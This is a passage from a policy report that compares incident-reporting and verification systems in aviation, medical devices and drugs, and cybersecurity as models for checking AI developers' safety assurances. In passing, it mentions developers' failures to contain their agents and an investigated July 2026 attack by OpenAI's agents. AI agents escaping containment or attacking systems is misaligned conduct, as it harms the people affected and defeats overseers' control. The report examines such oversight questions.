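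Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about Washington's airspace in 11 years, and only about one in 1,900 concerned a close call between an airplane and a helicopter. Someone who did not already suspect this danger could easily have missed these warnings before the accident.

But some controllers at the airport did suspect it. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas on helicopter charts as "hotspots". The FAA refused, partly because it used that term only for places on the ground.

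The NTSB's probable cause statement, quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, includes the FAA's failure to regularly review the available data and to act on recommendations. The FAA also could not show that it had reviewed Washington's helicopter routes every year, as its own rules required. Some of its staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

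The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters and their locations. This would largely avoid the usual problem that publishing reports makes people less candid, because radar records an encounter whether or not anyone wants to report it. Outsiders could then have compared official assurances about Washington with the database, without relying on the FAA to choose which events to disclose.

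### Confidential reports and passengers

In *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, defends confidential reporting. He once entered restricted airspace near a California airport because another radio call had blocked part of a controller's instruction. He reported this to NASA because it would protect his identity and could not punish him. A blocked transmission also mattered in Washington, where the helicopter's crew did not hear the words "pass behind that" because one of them had pressed a microphone switch while the controller was speaking.

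Accascina recommends keeping AI incident reports confidential and publishing the lessons, with only narrow exceptions. Denmark made its aviation reports confidential for similar reasons. This approach can make flying safer, but a passenger cannot use a general lesson about blocked radio calls to find out which airline has the most near misses or to check an airline's claim that its pilots have reported no problems. Protecting pilots does not always require removing the airline's name, although at a small airline the name alone might identify the pilot.

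The neutral body that holds the reports may also be tempted to protect the industry. In 2007 NASA refused to release the results of a large survey of pilots about safety problems, partly because publication might reduce public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. After criticism from Congress, it released an edited version of the data at the end of that year. Unlike voluntary reports, a survey of randomly chosen pilots can be used to estimate how often problems occur, so the results were more useful to passengers and more awkward for airlines.

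Justin Philip Flores, a reader of the CircleID article, objected that aviation is a poor model for AI because lawmakers would find it hard to offer immunity to companies that had recently disclosed several failures to contain their agents. Flores added that controllers can see aircraft on radar without waiting for a report, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what developers volunteered. Flores is right about that difference, and it matters more given the Washington case, where radar revealed far more encounters than people reported. A confidential reporting system for AI would be a much weaker check if the developer controlled all the logs.

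### Accident investigation as a model

After an accident, investigators know which questions to ask. The NTSB searched years of data for encounters between airplanes and helicopters near one airport, and congressional investigators searched Boeing's files for what the company had known about one system. Before the accidents, an outsider would have had to pick these dangers out of thousands, using records that omitted names or were not public. A newspaper found the MAX complaints with a simple search, but only after the second crash. Readers of public registers might still detect false assurances earlier if they had a specific suspicion, as Washington's controllers did.

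The NTSB can also compel evidence by subpoena and question officials at public hearings. Because it does not run air traffic control, it has less reason than the FAA to protect the FAA's reputation. On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, it published an urgent recommendation to close the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever planes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts three days later, more than a decade after controllers had first proposed something similar.

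These powers have limits. Homendy testified that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information it had promised, or gave incomplete answers. The NTSB also cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, as the FAA's refusal to require more receivers had shown. The incident regime that Ortega proposes for AI would be stronger, because a government agency would have extensive access to the AI system after an incident and could require every relevant developer to strengthen its safeguards. By contrast, METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, had no legal power to compel evidence.

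An agency that could both investigate and require changes would be less independent than the NTSB in one way, because it would have to investigate its own decision if a safeguard it had approved later failed. American aviation avoids this by having the NTSB investigate and the FAA decide which changes to require. A similar division for AI would need at least two agencies with enough technical staff. The investigating agency would also have to treat near misses as seriously as the NTSB treats accidents if it was to expose a false assurance before anyone died.

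## Medicine: audits of adverse-event registers and re-analysis of public trial data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes millions of individual reports about medical devices and drugs, with the manufacturers' names. Outsiders have used these reports to show that manufacturers often report late and file deaths in the wrong category. But in the best-known challenge to a drug company's assurances, outsiders relied on clinical trials, which record how many patients took a drug as well as how many came to harm.

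### The device and drug registers

The device register is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers have 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). The duty therefore covers many near misses of the kind that California's SB 53 leaves out. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

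According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury involving a medical device. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. Doctors and patients may report but do not have to.

A MAUDE entry usually names the manufacturer and brand, describes the event, and gives the dates the manufacturer learned of it and the FDA received the report. Anyone can therefore check whether the manufacturer met the reporting deadline, while even officials may be unable to check this for AI developers under SB 53. However, under a federal rule, a report is not an admission that the device caused the event, so a manufacturer can report an injury and still deny responsibility.

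The drug register was called the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS, until 2026. Drug companies have 15 days to report an event that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. They report other events quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annually.

In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns readers not to use the reports to calculate event rates, track them over time or compare devices. It explains that the reports lack information on how often devices are used, and that nobody has verified that the device caused the event.

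The FDA is replacing its separate registers with a single one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. It opened in March 2026 with reports on drugs, vaccines and cosmetics, which the FDA said it would publish in real time instead of quarterly. Device reports were due to follow by the end of May. In September the agency's website still described MAUDE, the device register, as active and updated monthly, which could mean that the move was delayed or that the page was out of date.

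In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note to companies, the law firm Morgan Lewis points out that the duty to report has not changed. The firm expects the new search and charting tools to encourage patients' groups and plaintiffs' lawyers to do their own analyses. But these groups and lawyers will still lack exposure data, and faster publication does not make a report more accurate.

### Late, misfiled and hidden reports

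Researchers writing in The BMJ in 2025 used the dates in MAUDE to audit manufacturers. They measured how long each report took to reach the FDA after the manufacturer learned of the event, across 4,432,548 reports received from September 2019 to December 2022.

| Time to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
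| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, opens with the claim that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Schneider's (2025) headline, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, was more accurate. In the study, 600,497 reports were late, or 16% of those with usable dates. About 1,000 of the late reports concerned deaths.

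Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Becton Dickinson, one of the manufacturers with the most late reports, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that it had not held back customers' complaints. It said that after an inspection in March 2020 it had reviewed two million old service records and reported what it found. If so, some of its late reports came from a more thorough search, for which the company deserves some credit. But they also show that it had evidence of malfunctions for up to two years without recognising or reporting it.

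The audit could not find events that a manufacturer never reported, and it relied on the manufacturers' own dates. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because the foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists later found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA. Until Philips filed them, nobody could have told from the register that they were missing.

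Misfiled reports are harder to find than late ones, because someone has to read the descriptions. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration* (2021), a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, used software to search MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". It found 290,141 reports, and reporters had filed about half of them as deaths. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the others and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. This suggests that about 31,552 reports of deaths, or 17% of the total, were filed in other categories.

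The FDA objected that the word "death" in a report does not necessarily make it a device death, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). This is fair, because a patient may die of something else. But the FDA's rules also require companies to file a report as a death if the cause is unknown, so the category should include many doubtful cases. The 17% is probably best treated as an upper estimate of the misfiled share. The researchers and the FDA also disagree about the consequences of misfiling. The researchers write that death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report, while the FDA says that it reviews all reports.

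The largest gap in the register resulted from official policy. From 1997 the FDA let some manufacturers send it summaries of familiar problems instead of individual public reports. The policy was originally meant to reduce paperwork. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a former official said that about 15 staff were reading thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. But the summaries went into a database that the public could not see. Few people knew it existed, and a former head of the FDA said he had never heard of it.

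After a surgical stapler locked during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A consultant to device companies told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports for doctors. Such a printout would badly mislead a doctor even if every page were accurate.

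The FDA ended the programme in 2019, after the article appeared, and released the old data. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million reports, while ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* put the number at more than 6 million. Shuren, the agency's head of devices, said in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that it had granted 108 exemptions. He defended the programme by saying it covered well-known risks, often already described on the label. This explains why FDA staff did not need to read every report, but it doesn't justify hiding the totals from surgeons choosing a stapler.

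One patient sued the stapler maker Covidien, alleging that it had hidden its staplers' risks by keeping its reports out of the public database. Covidien denied her claims and said the FDA had invited it to file summaries, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. It is hard to hold a company responsible when an official exemption makes its product look safer than it is.

The end of an exemption can mislead readers too. Covidien's parent company, Medtronic, reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after losing its exemption. Anyone who didn't know about the change could have concluded that staples had become much more dangerous.

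Under a newer programme, manufacturers can still summarise malfunctions quarterly, but not deaths or serious injuries. The summaries are public, and a single entry may represent many events. In an extreme case from before 2019, a public report of one injury involving pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, had an attached spreadsheet, visible only to the FDA, that listed 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits.

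Despite these faults, the register helps the FDA notice problems. Reports in it prompted almost half of the agency's safety communications about devices from 2011 to 2019, according to a study described by MedTech Dive. A cluster of similar reports can justify investigating a device even if nobody can calculate a rate from it.

### Rosiglitazone and the trial register

In 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children. The company settled by paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post summaries of its drug trials on a public website. The website also covered trials of the company's diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia.

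Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic found these summaries and combined them with published trials and FDA documents. Their article in the New England Journal of Medicine, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (2007), pooled 42 trials. About 15,600 patients took rosiglitazone, and about 12,300 took a placebo or another treatment.

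The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and 1 means no difference. Because heart attacks were rare in the trials, 1.43 means the risk was about 43% higher with rosiglitazone. For deaths from heart disease and strokes, the odds ratio was 1.64, but the interval of 0.98 to 2.74 included 1, so chance could more easily explain that result.

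Adding together the patients from all the trials would have made heart attacks appear slightly less common with rosiglitazone. There were 86 in the rosiglitazone group (about 0.55% of patients) and 72 in the comparison group (about 0.59%). The main reason is a trial that lasted about four years and accounted for 68 of the 158 heart attacks. Only a third of its patients received rosiglitazone, so most of its heart attacks were in the comparison group, even though the rate was higher among rosiglitazone patients (1.9% compared with 1.4%). Nissen and Wolski avoided this error by comparing patients only within the same trial and then combining the results.

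The FDA's drug register could hardly have revealed such an increase. Heart attacks are common among people with type 2 diabetes, so when a patient has one, the doctor has little reason to suspect the drug or file a report. Even thousands of reports would not have shown whether the patients would have had fewer heart attacks on another treatment.

GlaxoSmithKline said it strongly disagreed with the article's conclusions and called the evidence incomplete. But the company had pooled its own trials and found a 31% increase in heart problems caused by reduced blood flow. It had given that analysis to the FDA in 2006, and the agency was still reviewing it when Nissen and Wolski published theirs. Their article was therefore a check on the regulator as well as on the company. The FDA issued a safety alert the day the article appeared.

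The estimate was fragile, however. Few of the trials were designed to study heart attacks, and Nissen and Wolski had only summaries, so they could not check individual cases or account for when each heart attack occurred. George Diamond and colleagues reanalysed the data later in 2007 using methods that included trials with no heart attacks, and found smaller increases that chance could explain.

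GlaxoSmithKline's RECORD trial followed 4,447 patients for an average of 5.5 years. Its 2009 results showed no overall increase in deaths and hospital stays from heart and circulatory disease, though heart failure was about twice as common with rosiglitazone. The estimated increase in heart attacks was 14%, with a confidence interval from a 20% reduction to a 63% increase. RECORD therefore neither confirmed nor ruled out Nissen and Wolski's estimate of a 43% increase.

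In September 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients whose diabetes other drugs could not control, and European regulators suspended it. An FDA reviewer had questioned how staff on the RECORD trial handled some cases, so the agency required an independent team at Duke University to re-examine them. The team's results were similar to the original ones. The FDA concluded that the trial showed no higher risk of heart attack or death than with standard diabetes drugs, and in 2013 it lifted most of the restrictions but kept the warning about heart failure.

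GlaxoSmithKline later released data on individual patients, which Joshua Wallach and colleagues reanalysed in The BMJ in 2020. They estimated a 17% increase in heart attacks, with an interval from an 8% reduction to a 51% increase. In most of the trials they could compare, the patient data contained more heart attacks than the company's public summaries. They also found a clearer increase in a combined measure of heart attacks, heart failure and deaths.

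Nissen and Wolski probably overestimated how much the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, and it is still unsettled whether it raises the risk at all. But they showed that the company's evidence was too weak to support confident assurances that the drug was safe for the heart. In December 2008 the FDA set a numerical standard for such assurances about new diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to provide enough data to rule out an 80% increase in the risk of serious heart and circulatory problems, and eventually enough to rule out a 30% increase.

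In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to report certain safety data about rosiglitazone to the FDA between 2001 and 2007, as part of a $3 billion settlement that covered several drugs. The company also settled, without admitting, government allegations that it had promoted rosiglitazone as good for the heart despite warnings on the label.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a public register of every safety test a developer runs on a model, including those it leaves out of the system card. Outsiders could then pool results across tests, as Nissen and Wolski did with drug trials, and would know how many runs each test included. They would still need a comparison group, such as an older model given the same test, and the developer would have to describe failures consistently.

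### Hip implants and the value of a denominator

A patient registry, unlike a register of complaints, records every patient who receives an implant and any operation to replace an implant that fails. Anyone with access to the data therefore knows how many implants are at risk and can calculate a failure rate.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its ASR metal-on-metal hip in 2003. Australia's national registry identified it in 2007 as failing more often than expected. DePuy withdrew it from Australia in late 2009, citing commercial reasons, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then, data from the registry for England and Wales showed that about 12% of one version and 13% of the other had to be replaced within five years. The limit in British guidance at the time was 10% over ten years.

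About 93,000 people had received the implant, roughly a third of them in the United States, which had no comparable national registry. MAUDE could not substitute for one because it does not record how many patients have an implant.

DePuy had suggested that surgeons were positioning the implant badly. A registry can help test that explanation because the same surgeons also use other companies' implants. If only their ASR implants fail unusually often, the ASR is either badly designed or unusually hard to position, and patients would want to know either way.

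The New York Times reported in 2013 that Johnson & Johnson had estimated internally, soon after the recall, that nearly 40% of the implants would fail within five years. The company did not publish that estimate and was publicly playing down similar British findings at the time. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, the most damaging analysis was in the company's files, but here outsiders already had good evidence of their own.

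Registries are slow, because an implant has to be in use for years before anyone can measure its five-year failure rate. They also miss patients who are in pain but never have another operation. And a complete registry helps outsiders only if they can see results for each product. The FDA required Edwards Lifesciences to track every American patient who received one of its heart valves, but let it report deaths from that registry in summaries. According to KFF Health News, the company reported more than 1,800 deaths this way from 2016 to early 2019, with almost no detail available to the public.

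### Medical devices that use AI

MAUDE already covers AI products, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. Babic and colleagues examined 823 FDA-cleared AI devices and found only 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023. Most concerned two kinds of product: a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app (275).

The study states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its own breakdown by product type doesn't support the 98% figure, because the four largest types account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, and no four devices could account for more than that. The reports are still highly concentrated, but the contrast with other devices may be much smaller than the study suggests.

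Babic and colleagues point out that the makers of the two most-reported products may simply be the most diligent at reporting. Many of the glucose meter reports were of user errors, such as using an expired test strip. Both reports filed as deaths also involved the meter, but neither family thought it was responsible. A system for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts.

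None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. Location matters particularly for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients.

An AI device can also have a serious known problem without any public report. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices. MAUDE had no report for 29 of those, and 22 of the 29 were also missing from the European notices.

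Some of these companies may have found the fault in their own tests before it affected any patient, so a recall without a report does not prove that anyone broke the rules. The researchers also matched records by device and manufacturer name, which could miss some matches. But a hospital that took an empty record as a sign of safety would have been wrong about at least 22 devices.

Some AI failures do not fit the reporting form. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the estimate may still be right, because it implied a 20% chance of that. If only 30 of 100 patients given the same estimate have the disease, the device is clearly overestimating the risk, but no single case proves it, so no doctor would have a malfunction to report.

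Other problems also appear only across many patients. The relationship between symptoms and disease may change after a device goes on sale (concept drift), or the mix of patients may change (covariate shift). A device may also give very different answers for similar patients, or work well on average but badly for one ethnic group. If a tool is merely useless, doctors may stop looking at it without telling anyone.

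Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers file a quarterly report if they have substantially changed the training data or the conditions in which the device is used. Regulators would then know when to retest the device. But the researchers acknowledge that the patient population can change without the manufacturer noticing. A report of a change also would not show whether the device had become less accurate. That would require comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients, including all those for whom nobody filed an adverse-event report.

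## Cybersecurity: security statements tested by reviews and enforcement cases

Many companies publish statements about how they protect their customers' data, much as AI developers describe their safeguards. American law also requires many companies to report security breaches, and several government bodies publish those reports. But when officials compared the security statements of Microsoft, SolarWinds and Uber with what had happened, the most important evidence came from inside the companies and did not appear on any public list.

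### Which records are public

| Record | What it covers | What the public can read | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health department's breach portal | Breaches of unsecured health data affecting 500 or more people | The organisation's name, the number of people affected, the kind of breach and the date of the report | Smaller breaches; the date of the breach |
| State attorneys general's lists | Breaches of certain personal data | Varies: California posts the letter sent to victims, and Maine also gives the dates of the breach and its discovery | Break-ins that expose no personal data |
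| Securities filings under Item 1.05 | Cybersecurity incidents that a public company considers material to investors | The whole filing | Incidents the company considers immaterial; most technical detail |
| Vulnerability catalogues | Flaws in software and hardware products | The product, the flaw and usually its severity | Break-ins; many flaws in cloud services |
| Reports to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, under a 2022 law not yet in force | Substantial incidents at critical infrastructure companies | No individual reports | Everything CISA does not choose to publish in anonymous form |

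According to CNA, all 50 states have breach-notification laws, but there is no comprehensive federal one. An entry on the health portal or a state list can refute a company's claim that it has never had a breach of that kind. But the entry seldom shows whether a promised safeguard was working, because the company doesn't have to describe its safeguards in detail.

The numbers can also be badly wrong at first. When Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, reported a ransomware attack to the health department in July 2024, it was still counting the people affected and gave the number as 500, the minimum for the portal. It later raised the figure to 100 million, and by the following summer to about 193 million.

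Public companies must file under Item 1.05 within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to decide without unreasonable delay, which still leaves them some discretion. In 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use a different heading to report incidents they had not found to be material. A count of only Item 1.05 filings will therefore miss some disclosed incidents.

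### Confidential reports under CIRCIA

The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

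Companies still did not have to comply with the law more than four years after Congress passed it. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and then its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It also missed the new September target, sending the rule to the White House on 1 October. The White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026).

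According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule is likely to take effect in early 2027. Companies will have to report an incident only if it "actually jeopardizes" a system or its data, which excludes most near misses. They will also have to send CISA new information as they learn it, whereas California's SB 53 makes such updates optional for AI developers.

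CIRCIA exempts the reports from freedom-of-information laws and keeps them out of evidence in court. Regulators generally may not base an enforcement action on information they obtained solely from a report. If a company advertised round-the-clock monitoring and then told CISA that nobody was monitoring the system hackers entered, CISA would know the advertisement was false, but a regulator would have to prove it with other evidence.

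Companies that fail to report lose much of this protection. CISA can subpoena them and may pass what it learns to prosecutors or regulators. This gives companies a good reason to report, but it also means that officials usually cannot use the most candid account of an incident against the company.

### Why counts of vulnerabilities are a poor measure of security

CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, added about 40,000 entries in 2024. CISA keeps a much shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and added fewer than 200 to it that year. A CVE entry is therefore weak evidence that anyone has been harmed.

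As with AI incidents, a company that looks hard for flaws and publishes them will appear less secure than one that fixes them quietly. Counts also depend on how flaws are recorded. In February 2024, the developers of Linux began issuing their own CVE numbers and gave one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. The annual count for the core of Linux rose from hundreds to thousands, though the code had not suddenly become worse.

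Many flaws in cloud services never receive a CVE number. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that cloud providers do not always publish a flaw when customers don't need to do anything to fix it. A company could therefore reduce its count of published flaws by moving a product from customers' computers to its own cloud, without making the product safer. In June 2024 Microsoft said it would start publishing critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do, which would raise its count even if the services were no less safe.

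A count also gives a flaw that lets a stranger take over a server the same weight as one that crashes a rarely used feature, and it doesn't adjust for how much code a product contains or how many people use it. Individual entries are more useful than totals. For example, an entry on CISA's list can contradict a company's claim that nobody has exploited a particular flaw. But neither catalogue would record that a company's staff used weak passwords or that somebody had stolen one of its encryption keys.

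### Microsoft's explanation of a stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the tokens that Microsoft's systems accept as proof of a login. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let the hackers use it to open company and government mailboxes too. They entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals.

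The State Department, one of the victims, discovered the intrusion. It had bought a more expensive Microsoft licence that included detailed logs of mailbox access, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual activity. Few if any other victims had these logs, so most had to rely on Microsoft's account. The Commerce Department could not see what had happened before Microsoft switched the logs on, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

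On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It said that a system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory to a file that contained the key, and that the hackers had access to this file through an engineer's account. Microsoft had never found a file containing the key, and had established only that these events could have happened.

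Microsoft soon realised that the post was inaccurate, and told the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, in November 2023. But it described the errors to the Board as "not material" and did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked what it planned to do.

The Board was right to disagree. A customer who thought Microsoft knew how the key had been stolen could reasonably assume that Microsoft had closed the security gap. If Microsoft did not know, the hackers might still have had a way in, or might have taken other keys.

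The decisive evidence was Microsoft's own admission to the Board, which had no power to subpoena the company. Outsiders could check some of Microsoft's other statements. Wiz, a cloud security company, studied how the key worked and concluded that it could have opened many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first indicated. But nobody outside Microsoft could have established that a file the company held did not contain the key.

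A public register would not have solved this problem, because an incident report filed by Microsoft in September 2023 would presumably have given the same mistaken cause. To expose the mistake, an official would have had to ask Microsoft what evidence supported its explanation, and ask again when the company learned more.

The Board did not last long enough to make this a regular practice. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* describes the Board as an advisory body with direct access to the president and the homeland security secretary. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board's. By then the Board had completed three reviews and was investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

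### SolarWinds and its security statement

SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their computer networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to this software, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The discovery again came from a victim, the security company FireEye, which used the software and found the code in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools.

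In a "Security Statement" on its website, SolarWinds told customers that it enforced strong passwords, gave employees only the access their jobs required and followed recognised practices for writing secure software. In October 2023 the SEC charged SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, with fraud. The SEC's announcement, *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023), contrasted the company's public statements with its internal assessments, including a 2018 presentation in which an engineer had called the company's system for remote access "not very secure".

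In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to proceed. The statement made specific assertions about passwords and access that the company's internal documents could contradict. He rejected the claims over the company's blog posts, podcasts and press releases because their general praise of its security was too vague for investors to rely on. He also rejected claims that SolarWinds' disclosures after the attack had misled investors, finding that the SEC was relying on hindsight.

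The attack gave the SEC a reason to investigate SolarWinds, but the part of the case that survived did not depend on it. If SolarWinds was giving too many employees administrator access in 2018, its security statement was false then, whether or not Russian hackers ever exploited that access.

At that stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish that the statement was false. SolarWinds later argued that it had followed the practices it described and that the SEC had mistaken particular lapses for a general failure. This defence is serious because even a company with good controls will have internal documents in which engineers complain about lapses.

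No court decided who was right. In July 2025 the parties told the judge they had reached a settlement in principle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same charges again. In the *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the SEC said only that it considered dismissal appropriate "in the exercise of its discretion". McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the SEC did not explain in the document what had changed since July.

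The central documents in the case were internal to SolarWinds, and the SEC had investigative powers to obtain them. Outsiders could see some warning signs earlier. In 2019 a security researcher told the company that the password to one of its servers was visible on a public website. Investors who sued in 2021 alleged that a security adviser had left in protest after executives ignored his warnings. SolarWinds settled that suit for $26 million without admitting wrongdoing.

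The SEC had more success against four of the attack's victims. In October 2024 Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast agreed to pay a combined total of about $7 million over statements that allegedly played down what the hackers had done. According to the SEC, Unisys had described the risk of a cyberattack as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken in twice and taken data. None of the four admitted or denied the findings. An accurate incident record would have been strong evidence here, because the alleged falsehood was about whether an incident had occurred.

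### Uber's second breach

In February 2015 Uber disclosed that an intruder had in 2014 obtained the names and driver's licence numbers of about 50,000 of its drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, responded by investigating the company's security. It demanded documents and written answers, including details of any other breaches.

The FTC examined two of Uber's public claims. Uber had said that it closely monitored its employees' access to information about riders and drivers. According to the FTC, Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014, stopped using it within a year and then, for more than nine months, rarely monitored access. Uber had also promised that customers' data was securely stored. The FTC alleged that Uber's engineers had shared a single key that gave them full access to data in the cloud, and that an intruder got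 in with the key after one of them posted it on a public website.

Uber's head of security, Joe Sullivan, testified to the FTC under oath in November 2016. Ten days later, hackers told him of a new breach. They had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers, again using a key that engineers had left in their code. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. It did not tell the FTC, the drivers or the states.

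The FTC therefore announced a settlement in August 2017 without knowing about the second breach. That autumn a law firm investigating Sullivan's team for Uber's board found the breach, and Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, made it public in November. In April 2018 the FTC revised the settlement, which was not yet final. The new terms required Uber to report certain future breaches to the agency or face fines, and to hand over every outside audit of its privacy programme instead of only the first. Uber also paid $148 million to settle with the states.

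In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. His lawyers had argued that others at Uber, including its chief executive at the time and a company lawyer, knew about the payment. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors could prove the concealment because they had the false agreements, the company's messages and his earlier testimony.

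For a year, the state breach lists did not include an Uber incident that affected 600,000 American drivers' licence numbers. Anyone who inferred from the lists that Uber had fixed its security after 2014 would have been wrong, including the FTC, which had the power to demand accurate information from the company.

### Registers and compelled documents

These cases suggest that compelled documents can prove a case once an inquiry begins, but public registers prompted only some of the inquiries. Uber's disclosure of its 2014 breach led to the FTC's investigation, whereas victims' discoveries started the inquiries into Microsoft and SolarWinds, and a review that Uber commissioned uncovered its second breach.

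However, three famous cases are a poor guide to how often registers prompt inquiries. The health department investigates every reported breach that affects 500 or more people. These investigations mostly examine whether the organisation followed the security rules, such as the requirement to assess its risks, rather than whether its advertising was true. But a finding that a hospital never assessed its risks is also evidence against any claim by the hospital that it did.

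The second half of the inference needs more qualification. Microsoft's admission was voluntary. The SEC had SolarWinds' documents but did not prove its case. Uber answered the FTC's demands incompletely, and the truth emerged only after the company changed its leadership. People with access to internal records, and a reason to compare them with the company's statements, settled the facts about Microsoft and Uber. The power to compel disclosure is essential when a company does not cooperate, and the threat of prosecution makes lying riskier.

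Sometimes an employee supplies the records. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold government agencies machines with security flaws while falsely claiming that their software met security standards. A former employee had brought the case under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Illumina denied the allegations. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines, so an incident register could not have replaced the employee's information.

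### Deception law as a check on safety claims

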